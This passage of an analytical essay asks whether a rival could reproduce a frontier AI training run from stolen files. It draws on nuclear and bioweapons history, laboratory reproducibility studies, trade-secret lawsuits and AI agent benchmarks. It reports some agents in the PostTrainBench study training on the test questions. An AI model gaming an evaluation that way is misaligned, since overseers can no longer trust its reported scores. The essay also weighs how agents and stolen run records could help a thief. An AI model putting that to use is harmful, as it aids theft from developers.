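The United States has had the same difficulty with its own records. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads. The government stopped making it in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, decided to refurbish the W76 submarine warhead, which required new Fogbank. The agency briefly considered a substitute. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, officials decided they could make the material again because they had made it before.

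They succeeded in 2008, at least a year late. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report from Congress's audit office, put the cost of the production problems at $69 million. GAO blamed the problems partly on lost knowledge, since the NNSA had kept few records of the process and almost all the experienced staff had left. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe but agreed that the retirements had complicated the work.

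Los Alamos published its own explanation in 2009. Its engineers had reproduced the historical process and still got material that was not right, because the old process had depended on something whose importance the original workers had never recognised. The workers could not have written it down or explained it in an interview, so the engineers could find it only through new experiments.

GAO blamed management more than lost knowledge. The nuclear weapons agency had identified Fogbank as one of its highest risks and planned for it, but it opened the new plant about a year late, did not use its pilot plant as planned and started late on a substitute. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation drew the same conclusion from GAO's findings, in response to politicians who were using Fogbank to argue for new weapons and factories. The agency's earlier refurbishment of the W87 warhead had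 run more than $300 million over budget and about two years late, and GAO had traced much of that to poor management too. Fogbank's cost and delay were therefore no worse than those of the W87 project, which involved no lost material.

### Evidence that outsiders can do it

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether physicists could design a working nuclear weapon without classified information. It recruited young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience. They chose the more difficult of the two known types, and in about two and a half years they produced a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible.

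Nobody built the design. The physicists could describe an experiment they wanted to run, and laboratory staff would reply with a calculated result. A real country would have to run the experiment itself, and would meet the practical problems that delayed Britain and the Soviet Union. The exercise therefore suggests that competent newcomers can recover a design, but it did not test manufacturing, where the programmes that had documents reported most of their trouble.

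The strongest evidence on manufacturing comes from the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the centrifuge's history in twenty countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp concluded that 14 of them had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many of today's developing countries could match. He argued that access to the technology had stopped being a serious constraint by the 1980s, because the basic machine dates from the 1960s and countries' own engineering has kept improving. MIT News reports his view that today's export controls would not have stopped the earlier programmes.

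Kemp's cases are about producing material, not designing weapons. They suggest that general engineering ability can replace most specialised help once a technology is old, though not that the work goes smoothly. Iran had ample information on centrifuges, but Carrigan describes how a number of its machines destroyed themselves because technicians made a small handling mistake that its engineers had not known to avoid. The engineers found the cause by trial and error and probably lost weeks of work.

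Carrigan also shows that "without foreign help" can be misleading. Successful states almost never recruited foreign weapons scientists, but many sent their own people to train in civilian laboratories abroad. South Africa sent five future laboratory heads to Argonne National Laboratory. These engineers had handled similar materials and reactors, though they had not worked on a bomb, and they took home skills that no design document contained.

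### Materials, industry, ambition and know-how

The table sets the cases side by side. The times run from the start of the weapons programme to its first nuclear test.

| Programme | Design documents | People from an earlier weapons programme | Time to first test | First test | Other causes of delay or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Detailed American design | None | 4 years | Worked | No plutonium and no industry to make it |
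| Britain | Manual written from memory | More than 20 | 5 years | Worked | Scarce staff and money, two design changes |
| France | None known | None in weapon design | 5 years | Worked | Political opposition |
| China | Scraps of Soviet data | None | About 9 years | Worked | Had to build much of the industry |
| Livermore | All of Los Alamos's | A few | About 6 months | Failed, as did the second | Novel designs |
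| Pakistan | Reported Chinese design | Uncertain | About 24 years | Worked | Political reasons not to test |
| Libya | Design from Khan's network | None | No test | None | Few engineers, no working plant |

Producing nuclear material probably determined how long most of the countries took. France, with no design to copy, took about as long as Britain and only a year longer than the Soviet Union. Either the documents and the Los Alamos veterans saved little time, or every programme had to wait for its reactors and plants, however much it knew about design. MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot separate the two explanations because every programme except Livermore's had to produce its own material, so they decline to estimate how long design alone takes. Livermore could draw on the national stock, which makes it the closest comparison to an AI rival with all the chips it needs, but its results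 reflect its ambitious designs.

Industry matters because building a weapon from a design requires certain factories and trades. The Soviet Union had strong physicists but still had to bring in senior engineers to organise production. A country can acquire this kind of knowledge from civilian reactors, ordinary explosives work or electronics. A state that already has those industries needs less help from the original designers than Libya did.

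Once these causes are set aside, there is little evidence that missing know-how makes a first attempt fail. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves call the successful first tests evidence against a strong version of their view, and as of 1995 they knew of no foreign programme whose first test had failed. The clearest exception is North Korea's first test, in 2006, which had an estimated yield of less than a kiloton and which most analysts considered a partial failure.

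The successes may partly reflect how much each programme spent to avoid failing. Los Alamos ran huge numbers of partial experiments without nuclear material because the plutonium had cost about a billion dollars to produce, and later programmes followed the same pattern. A first test therefore came after many smaller trials, in which failures were common and cheap. Dennis's prediction of more early failures fits those trials much better than the tests. His predictions of higher cost and longer delay fit both.

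The uninvention thesis has also changed since 1995. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees had expected the end of US nuclear testing in 1992 to erode designers' judgment. In 2012 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke described how the laboratories had instead rebuilt the credibility of their expertise around simulation and non-nuclear experiments. Sims has also shifted the emphasis from what designers know to the relations between the groups that design, produce and maintain weapons. On this view, a country could keep its designers and still lose the ability to build weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats disarmament as taking apart a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, of which tacit knowledge is one part. Fogbank fits this version of the thesis better than the original, because the people who ran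 the plant had retired, while the designers of the W76 had not disappeared.

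## Copying biological weapons and laboratory methods from documents

Most countries that built a nuclear weapon had to wait for plutonium or enriched uranium, so it is hard to tell how much time they lost to missing know-how. Biological weapons programmes had no such wait, because their starting materials exist in nature and drug companies use much of the same equipment. These weapons did not spread widely, though they should have if materials, documents and money were enough.

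In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, blames failures to produce biological weapons on the difficulty of acquiring expertise. She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers about how they had learned their work. By her count, only the United States and the Soviet Union ever produced working biological weapons.

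### What a protocol leaves out

Ouagrham-Gormley argues that written documents hold a small part of what a programme learns. Scientists change a procedure as they go and don't record the change, because they are short of time or don't think it matters. Much of the remaining knowledge is local, consisting of adjustments made to suit one building's equipment, supplies and staff. Some is communal, so no single scientist could write it all down.

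*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, gives an example from civilian research. A much-debated 2012 influenza paper took up eight pages of *Science* but drew on ten years of preparation and four years of experiments by a large team.

Experts may also be poor judges of how much they know. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls asking a former Soviet scientist whether a terrorist group could make an anthrax weapon. He immediately said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he thought of something else the group would have to know at every stage, and he finally conceded that it wasn't so simple. American veterans reacted the same way. Her questions may have steered them, but people who have done a job for years stop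 noticing parts of it, and they would probably leave those parts out of a manual.

Training logs are more complete than a laboratory notebook in this respect, because the notebook holds only what somebody chose to write.

### How secrecy slows learning

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), a journal article that preceded the book of the same title, argues that information and expertise are not enough to develop biological weapons without good organisation. Skills pass between people who work near each other and talk freely, which a secret programme has to prevent. It divides its staff into groups that know little about one another, so a scientist with a problem may never meet the colleague who has already solved it. The Soviet authorities deliberately kept their institutes separate, and the programme had great trouble moving from laboratory samples to larger quantities.

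Secret programmes also tend to choose people for their loyalty. Iraq replaced competent scientists with men the government trusted, and a dentist ran one of South Africa's facilities. Staff reported false results in programmes that punished failure, such as the Soviet and Iraqi ones.

A company that trained a model from stolen files might face a mild version of this problem. To hide the theft, it might show the files to only a few employees, and the engineers trying to repair a failing run might not be among them.

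### Five programmes compared

The table gives Ouagrham-Gormley's figures for the five programmes she studied. Aum Shinrikyo was the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995.

| Programme | Length | Cost | Staff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion | Included weapons experts | Several weapons based on long-known agents; work on engineered agents stayed exploratory |
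| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | Included weapons experts | A small arsenal that did not satisfy the military |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Mostly scientists without weapons experience | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Mostly scientists without weapons experience | Poisons for assassination |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Novices | Failure at every stage |

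The Soviet Union spent about 22 times as much per year on biological weapons as the United States. Yet Ouagrham-Gormley says in her reply to the reviewers that the two programmes had achieved similar results by the 1960s, although the Soviet one had started 20 years earlier. She attributes the Soviet waste to political interference, secrecy and poor coordination. The American programme also suffered from unreliable government support and the involvement of about a dozen agencies in its decisions.

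Both countries also took a long time to train people who were already good scientists. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new institute with leading virologists from the nearby university at Novosibirsk. Even with teachers from another Soviet weapons institute, the virologists took about five years to learn weapons work. American veterans told Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they understood the agents well enough to use them.

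The Iraqi and South African scientists are the closest match to a rival's engineers because they had general training but no experience of the specific task. The match is still poor. A rival's engineers would be working in their own field, whereas one of the Iraqi scientists, for example, was a cancer specialist in a programme that had chosen to work on bacteria and toxins.

### From Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk

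The best evidence about documents comes from transfers between institutes in the Soviet programme, where the original developers wanted the copy to succeed. Ouagrham-Gormley describes one in the podcast. An institute that had developed an anthrax weapon sent a second institute 400 pages of documentation and a sample of the material. The second institute tried for two years to produce the weapon and failed. It then asked the developers to come and work there. With their help it succeeded after three more years, but the result differed from the original because the staff had to adapt the process to their site.

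She doesn't name the two institutes in the interview. The second was probably at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, because she told the reviewers that Soviet scientists completed the production process for their anthrax weapon there. The original work took place at a military institute in Sverdlovsk, which had to cut it back after an accidental release in 1979 killed about 70 people.

*Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) describes how the Soviet authorities set up the new site. Construction began in 1982, next to a civilian biotechnology plant that supplied electricity, heat and some of the specialists. Between 1984 and 1987, core staff and equipment moved to the new site from Sverdlovsk, and other specialists came from a military institute in Kirov. The site had modern equipment and sent its recruits on special courses at leading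 institutes. It employed 350 people in 1984 and about 800 in 1991.

According to Bozheyeva and colleagues, the Stepnogorsk team developed its version in 1988. Ouagrham-Gormley writes in a reply that the process was completed in the early 1980s. The 1988 date fits better, because the work took five years and construction at the site began only in 1982.

If this was the transfer she described, it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The two years of failure must have overlapped with building and staffing the plant. Bozheyeva and colleagues also describe the 1988 product as the deadliest of its kind that the Soviet Union had made, so some of the last three years may have gone into improving the weapon. Even so, the recipient had full documentation, a sample, government support and eventually the people who wrote the documents, far more than a thief would normally get. It still needed about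 five years.

Moving to a new site can also disrupt a group's own work. Egert mentions delays and repeated failures when the Americans and Soviets moved development or production between sites. Aum Shinrikyo had similar trouble after it moved its work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area for security reasons. Inadequate documents are very unlikely to have caused the cult's trouble, because it was copying its own work.

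### Kathleen Vogel and the returning researcher

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their knowledge abroad, which gave them a practical reason to ask how such skills spread. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel says that this process was still poorly understood and applies ideas from the sociology of science to it.

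Ouagrham-Gormley, who works with Vogel, found that the important skills belonged to individuals at some institutes and mainly to teams at others. Western grants paid scientists to stay at their old institutes, often with their old colleagues, and she argues that this preserved the team knowledge that governments should have worried about most. By the same reasoning, losing one member of such a team is less serious than losing the whole group.

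Vogel also studied a New York laboratory that had synthesised poliovirus in the early 2000s from published information and commercially available materials. The experiment alarmed many people because it seemed that anyone could repeat it. Vogel talked to the scientists and found that the work depended on one manual preparation step, which some members of the laboratory did much better than others. The laboratory had built up that skill over decades.

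In the podcast, Ouagrham-Gormley describes a researcher from Belgium who came to learn the step, stayed for about a year and eventually did it successfully. Back in Belgium, he couldn't repeat it. The scientists suspected that the local water was different, but they were not sure. The New York laboratory itself sometimes failed without knowing why, and it tried to reduce the failures by always buying from the same suppliers.

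The Belgian researcher had the written method, a year of personal instruction and proof that he could do the work, but he could not take New York's conditions home with him. Hiring an expert would therefore not always solve the problems that a written method leaves unsolved.

### Breast cells and worms

Secrecy and bad management can't explain similar failures in open civilian research. In 2014 William Hines and colleagues described a collaboration between two respected laboratories, one in Berkeley and one in Boston, that studied cells from normal human breast tissue. Both groups labeled the cells with fluorescent markers and used machines to sort them by type. They followed what they thought was the same method and expected to see the same mixture of cell types, but their results consistently differed.

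The groups checked the machines, the chemicals and other likely causes, but they found out why their results differed only after scientists from the two laboratories worked side by side. Each group had to break up the tissue before sorting the cells. One stirred it vigorously for several hours, while the other rocked it gently for much longer. When both treated the tissue the same way, their results agreed.

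One sentence is enough to describe the difference. Neither laboratory had kept it secret or thought it important enough to compare. In Collins's terms, this was relational knowledge. Working side by side exposed it because a visitor could see what the hosts did routinely.

Gordon Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips (2017) described a more systematic effort in *Nature*. Their laboratories, in California, New Jersey and Oregon, tested whether certain chemicals lengthen the life of a tiny roundworm that biologists often use to study ageing. Published results on such chemicals had often conflicted. The three groups bought their materials from the same sources and wrote a common protocol, but still got different lifespans.

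Some of the causes were simple. For instance, one laboratory counted a worm's age from the day the egg was laid and another from the day it hatched. Staff also handled the worms differently. The groups kept making the protocol more specific until such differences disappeared.

In the main study, also published in 2017, Mark Lucanic and colleagues tested ten chemicals on 22 strains of worm. By then the three laboratories agreed well with one another, but when a single laboratory repeated its own trial with the same staff, building and instructions, the result often changed. Better documents had removed most of the difference between laboratories but not the variation between batches of worms.

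Biological methods are hard to copy for two reasons. Authors omit details whose importance they haven't noticed, though comparison with another laboratory can reveal them. Living material also varies from place to place and from week to week, so a laboratory has to adapt even a complete protocol to its own conditions, however many documents have leaked.

Training a model involves many unnoticed details, such as the repeated random seed that spoiled SmolLM3's first launch, but it varies much less than biological work. The same code and data on the same chips can produce identical numbers, and a stored data set doesn't change with the season. A rival has to adapt the recipe mainly where it has replaced something, such as the chips, the network or the text.

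### Other reasons the programmes failed

The five programmes Ouagrham-Gormley studied are less useful as evidence than her accounts of transfers. Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo had much less money than the superpowers and lacked people with the right training. The director of South Africa's programme also used it to enrich himself. Such programmes might have failed even with perfect documents and experienced advisers.

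Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book with Eden and colleagues, also objects that she never clearly defines success. He notes that South Africa's programme supplied assassination weapons to death squads, as the government had asked. In her reply, Ouagrham-Gormley points to a footnote that defines a working weapon as one able to cause mass casualties. By that standard, the two programmes with large budgets and experienced specialists succeeded and the three without them failed, so the comparison can't show whether expertise or money made the difference.

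Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as she says. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by protecting scientists from Moscow. She answers that every facility had party and security officials, and credits a few capable directors who worked around them. She adds that South Africa's scientists were left alone and did badly. Their exchange shows how hard it is to attribute the outcome of such a large programme to a single cause.

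Governments may also have had little reason to persist. Cross and Carus (2025) observe that biological weapons have shown limited military value and that international norms condemn them unusually strongly. If so, countries built less than they could have partly because they lacked interest.

These objections don't explain the Sverdlovsk transfer, the returning researcher or the breast-cell study, because in those cases the recipients had competent staff and wanted to succeed, and the original group wanted to help them.

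### How PCR became routine

Some laboratory methods that once took skill are now routine. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes many copies of a chosen piece of DNA, was developed in the 1980s by scientists at the biotechnology company Cetus. At first, a technician had to move the samples between temperatures by hand and add fresh enzyme in every cycle, because the heat destroyed it. Within a few years, a heat-resistant enzyme and a programmable heating machine made both steps unnecessary. Companies then sold ready-made kits, and PCR became a standard test in hospitals around the world.

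Hospitals could run PCR without a visit from its inventors because part of the inventors' skill had been built into the machine and the enzyme, and part had become normal training for technicians. Changes like this seriously weaken any claim that tacit knowledge is a permanent barrier.

Ouagrham-Gormley replies that machines never remove the need for skill. A former student of hers found that a PCR machine automates only the temperature changes, and that people still have to solve the problems the machine creates. Users of laboratory kits often ask colleagues online for help, and a solution that worked in one laboratory often fails in another. She is surely right that PCR still goes wrong, but an ordinary technician can usually fix the problem without a year's apprenticeship with the inventors.

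Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asks whether the book's conclusions will hold for CRISPR, a newer method of editing DNA that is much easier to use than earlier ones, and which skills CRISPR will still require. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, thinks the Soviet experience can't settle the matter. The Soviet programme had so many organisational problems that its failure to build weapons with genetic engineering is weak evidence of what a well-run programme could do.

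Ouagrham-Gormley notes that a decade after the first predictions about CRISPR, researchers were still learning how it worked. She complains that people immediately assume each new technology will make biological weapons much easier to develop, and would like them to estimate how much it helps a particular user. Her interviewer understood her to be arguing that such tools spread slowly, which is less reassuring than saying they won't spread. Some readers who accept her history also expect later advances to lower the barrier to developing these weapons. A 2026 trial has begun to test whether language models can help laboratory novices.

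Ouagrham-Gormley told an interviewer that she would worry about a technology that made living agents behave predictably, though she thought it would remove only part of the difficulty. Computer code already behaves far more predictably than a bacterium. If unpredictability is the main reason biological know-how is hard to copy from documents, a training recipe should be easier to copy than a biological protocol. It should also get easier to follow as more of the method becomes standard software, much as PCR became easier when companies began to sell machines for it.

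## Open tools, hired staff and AI models as substitutes for the original engineers

A rival with a stolen recipe can get some of the skill it lacks from training software that other developers have published, much as a hospital gets some of the inventors' skill when it buys a PCR machine. The rival can also hire people who have trained large models elsewhere, or use AI models to work on the code. Each of these supplies a different part of the knowledge missing from the documents.

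### Know-how in open software

Anyone can download programs that divide a model among thousands of chips. Nvidia has published one, Megatron-LM, since 2019.

Some of this software also builds in the judgement of the people who first dealt with a problem. Loss scaling, which stops small FP16 gradients from rounding to zero, originally used a factor that engineers often chose by hand. PyTorch now includes a version that an engineer can use without knowing how its settings were chosen. It starts the factor at 65,536, halves it after an overflow and doubles it after 2,000 consecutive steps without one.

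A fault in gradient accumulation remained in default code for years after the first complaint. Engineers use gradient accumulation when a batch doesn't fit in a chip's memory. They process the batch in pieces, add up the gradients and update the model once, which should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once. Some libraries, including Hugging Face's Transformers, instead averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages.

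Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with an average loss of 1, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 3. The correct loss is

(10 × 1 + 90 × 3) / 100 = 2.8

but the average of the two averages is

(1 + 3) / 2 = 2

Each token in the short piece then has nine times as much influence on the update as a token in the long one. The two results are the same when every piece has the same number of tokens, as is usual in pretraining. They differ in fine-tuning, where answers vary in length, and the only symptom is that the model learns slightly the wrong thing.

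Users had reported the mismatch by 2021, but it stayed in widely used software until October 2024. Benjamin Marie, who writes about language models, then noticed that accumulated and full batches gave different losses, and the developers of Unsloth, a fine-tuning library, traced the cause. Hugging Face soon changed Transformers to count the tokens in all the pieces first and divide the summed loss by that total. The knowledge had been public and explicit for three years but had reached few of the people who needed it, and they no longer had to know about it once the fix was in the default code.

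Defaults can also interfere with a stolen recipe. If the original team had noticed the fault early and added its own correction, a rival who installed the repaired library would correct the loss twice. It is safer to install the library versions that the original team used, including their faults, but this is easy only if the repository lists them.

Playbooks and logbooks are less dependable than code because the reader has to recognise when a passage applies. Hugging Face has published SmolLM3's faults in enough detail that an engineer could check for each of them in an afternoon. But Marin's engineers knew about query-key normalisation and still left it out. These documents mostly provide what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people can describe if they make the effort, and they provide it for the whole field rather than for one company's run.

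Companies that sell chips and cloud services can supply narrower knowledge, of how a particular machine behaves. BigScience had help from the Nvidia and Microsoft teams that wrote the software it used. But in August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run on Huawei's Ascend chips even with Huawei engineers in its offices. The report also blamed the chips' stability and slower connections, so missing know-how may have been a small part of the trouble.

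### What a hired engineer brings

The original engineers can answer questions that the code in a repository doesn't settle, such as whether an odd setting matters on different chips. They can also say which failed experiments were badly run. OPT's published paper gave the impression that plain gradient descent doesn't work at OPT's scale, but the engineers who ran the test knew that it had a bug.

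The French company Mistral had experienced people but, unlike the recipient of a leak, no files. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta, two of whom had worked on Meta's first Llama model, founded it in spring 2023. That September it released a 7-billion-parameter model that beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in Mistral's own tests. Mistral said it had assembled its team and rebuilt its training software and data pipeline from scratch in about three months. The model was small, and Meta had published a good deal about Llama, so the founders did not have to rely only on memory. Still, few groups working from documents have moved that fast.

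AI companies have paid large sums to hire experienced staff. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In January 2026 two founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a company that former OpenAI staff had started a year earlier, went back to OpenAI. High pay is only weak evidence that people are worth more than documents, because a company can't lawfully buy a competitor's repository, and a salary also pays for the person's future ideas and keeps them from working for competitors.

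One hire also knows less than the whole team did. Buck Shlegeris points out that AI companies keep some projects separate. He thinks a technical employee probably knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outside researcher doesn't. For a training run, the missing part might include the work of the group that the new employer most needs to understand. A rival would do better to hire two or three people from different groups than several from the same one.

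The law makes it easier to hire people than to take files. California, where many of these companies are based, voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In commentary on the same page as Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, trade secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler describes a 2020 case that Apple won as the defendant. The principle was that hiring someone who still knows a competitor's business is not misappropriation unless the new employer does something wrongful. An engineer can therefore legally take their judgement to a rival, although specific secrets remain protected even if the engineer only remembers them.

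### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

The best-documented dispute over both people and files concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li had sold about $7 million of company shares and resigned three days later. It also alleged that he had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to cover his tracks. Li has denied wrongdoing. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that by a September hearing, xAI was accusing him of taking its "entire code base", and his lawyer was worried that complying with an order could incriminate him.

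Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily ordered Li to give up his devices and accounts for examination. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. The work ban depended only on the files, because an examiner can confirm that a file is gone from a laptop but not that an engineer has forgotten a training run.

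xAI also sued OpenAI in September 2025, saying that it had hired xAI's staff to get at its secrets. OpenAI set out its answers in OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), which is one party's account.

| xAI's allegation | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| A recruiter sent Li a link to a storage site, and the next day he uploaded xAI's source code to a personal account | The link led to recruitment paperwork, and xAI never claimed that the code reached OpenAI |
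| Li presented confidential information in a job interview | The presentation never happened |
| Jimmy Fraiture, another engineer, copied source code before he joined OpenAI | By xAI's own account, he deleted it before he started work |
| Other former staff who knew secrets also joined | Having had access to a secret is not the same as misusing it |

Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* quotes her finding that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI had induced the thefts, or that the former employees had "used any stolen trade secrets once employed by OpenAI". xAI then made a narrower claim, alleging that Li had revealed in his interview how the company did reinforcement learning and post-training for Grok 4. On 15 June Lin dismissed that too, for good. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit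 against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she held that asking candidates about their past work was routine. Even if Li had revealed secrets, Tishler explains, xAI had alleged only that OpenAI passively received them, which isn't enough under the federal law.

xAI gave notice of an appeal in July (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*), and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs. xAI was still opposing that request in August (Clough, 2026, *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid*).

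These cases show very little about whether stolen training files work. Li never joined OpenAI, so the code Li allegedly stole never ran on OpenAI's computers. Lin decided whether xAI had described an offence by OpenAI and had no reason to ask whether the files would have helped. OpenAI also had its own recipe and experienced staff, so any benefit from xAI's code would have been a small improvement to a working system. The rival considered here would be trying to train its first comparable model.

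Even a trial might not have settled the question. A plaintiff would have to show that a specific file shaped one of the model's abilities, and Beck Reed Riden points out that the people who build these models can't fully explain how the models work. Courts in other industries have relied on indirect evidence. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, a dispute over design software, that evidence included odd bugs that appeared in both the original product and its rival. Closely copying a training repository could leave similar evidence.

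WeRide, a self-driving car company, alleged that its former chief executive and its head of hardware took its source code to a new company, AllRide. Ten weeks after the head of hardware's last day, AllRide gave an advanced driving demonstration. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time, and in 2019 the court granted a preliminary injunction partly on that basis. AllRide also put its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, although most competitors put theirs elsewhere. The expert said the stolen code would work only with the radar there. If the expert was right, copying the code saved a great deal of time. But AllRide had people who knew the code, and it copied the hardware as well, so the case can't show how useful the code would have been without those people and that hardware.

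### AI agents as training engineers

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to try next. A rival could use agents to do some of the missing engineers' work, but how much they can do changes from month to month.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the building of a frontier model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing the training. It also describes a test that Anthropic runs on each new Claude model and calls a miniature version of an experimental research loop. Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person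 would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Anthropic measured its own product, and the code was small enough for the agent to test each change quickly. The size of the gain also depends on how slow the starting code was. ByteDance's engineers gained far less when tuning runs that were already well designed. The agents' result is still useful to a rival, who would have to adapt unfamiliar code to new machines and would want it to run fast.

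Independent benchmarks cover other parts of the job. In CORE-Bench, a 2024 test from Princeton University, an agent gets the code and data of a published paper and must install everything, run it and report the results. Anthropic notes that agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later. The task is close to what a rival would do first with a stolen repository, though on a tiny scale. Rebuilding a paper without its code was harder for earlier models. In OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, the best model earned about 27% of the marks on the three papers for which people earned 41%. That model is now several generations old.

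*PostTrainBench*, from early 2026, tests AI agents on the second stage of training. Each agent has ten hours and one chip to improve a small base model's score on a given test. The best agent averaged about 23%, compared with about 51% for versions that the models' developers tuned with far more time and computing power. The researchers also caught some agents training on the test questions. A rival would need to watch for that, because it raises scores without improving the model.

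In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is a system that could set its own research questions.

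In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors judged the resulting papers and rejected both. Repeating one study with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a similar result. The test covered only two papers, and authors may judge rival versions of their own work harshly.

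The rejection matters less to a thief than to an honest competitor. A stolen recipe already contains the results of the research, including the architecture and data mixture, which the agents seem to have been worst at choosing. The remaining work is largely engineering. If the thief also has the run records, much of that engineering has a fixed target, and agents do best at this kind of work. An agent can keep changing the adapted code until its loss curve and internal values match the original's. Without the records or the original data, the agent would have to judge for itself whether a slightly high loss meant a bug.

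A rival may not be able to rely on the best models, however. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic says it has limited Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as those about pretraining pipelines and distributed training infrastructure. Willison found the passage through a post titled "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". An engineer who didn't know that the help was worse could waste weeks on it. Pasting stolen code into another company's service could also give that company evidence of the theft. A rival could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own chips, but that model would be somewhat weaker.

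### Why novices in a laboratory gained less

The best controlled trial of language models as a substitute for practical experience comes from biology. In a study published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. The novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together model one way of producing a virus.

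Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five separate tasks. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers' best estimate from all the tasks combined was that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

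Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, and the results of this one can't be applied directly to training code. In the laboratory the model could only advise. The novice had to describe what was happening, understand the reply and carry it out by hand, and might learn days later that the cells had died. An agent debugging a training program reads the exact error message, changes a line of code and tests the result within minutes. This work requires almost none of what Collins calls somatic knowledge, the skill in the hands. The rival's engineers are also not novices, so they could check much of what an agent tells them.

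### An unfamiliar run at full size

AI agents already help with frontier training runs, but they work alongside the people who designed those runs. OpenAI said in February 2026 that its staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's own training. No published study appears to show agents fixing a failing frontier-scale run on their own, without help from anyone who knew the recipe. That may be partly because only a few companies could run such a test, and they have little reason to publish the results.

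Agents seem well suited to finding some of the faults described in earlier sections. An agent reviewing Marin's code before the launch could have tested in seconds whether the shuffling formula mixed the data. Comparing the starting weights on two chips would have immediately revealed SmolLM3's repeated random seed. Hugging Face's engineers found it through small experiments, and agents could run many such experiments at once. Agents can also read months of stolen logs and messages, which few human teams would have the patience to do, so run records are more valuable to a thief than they were a few years ago.

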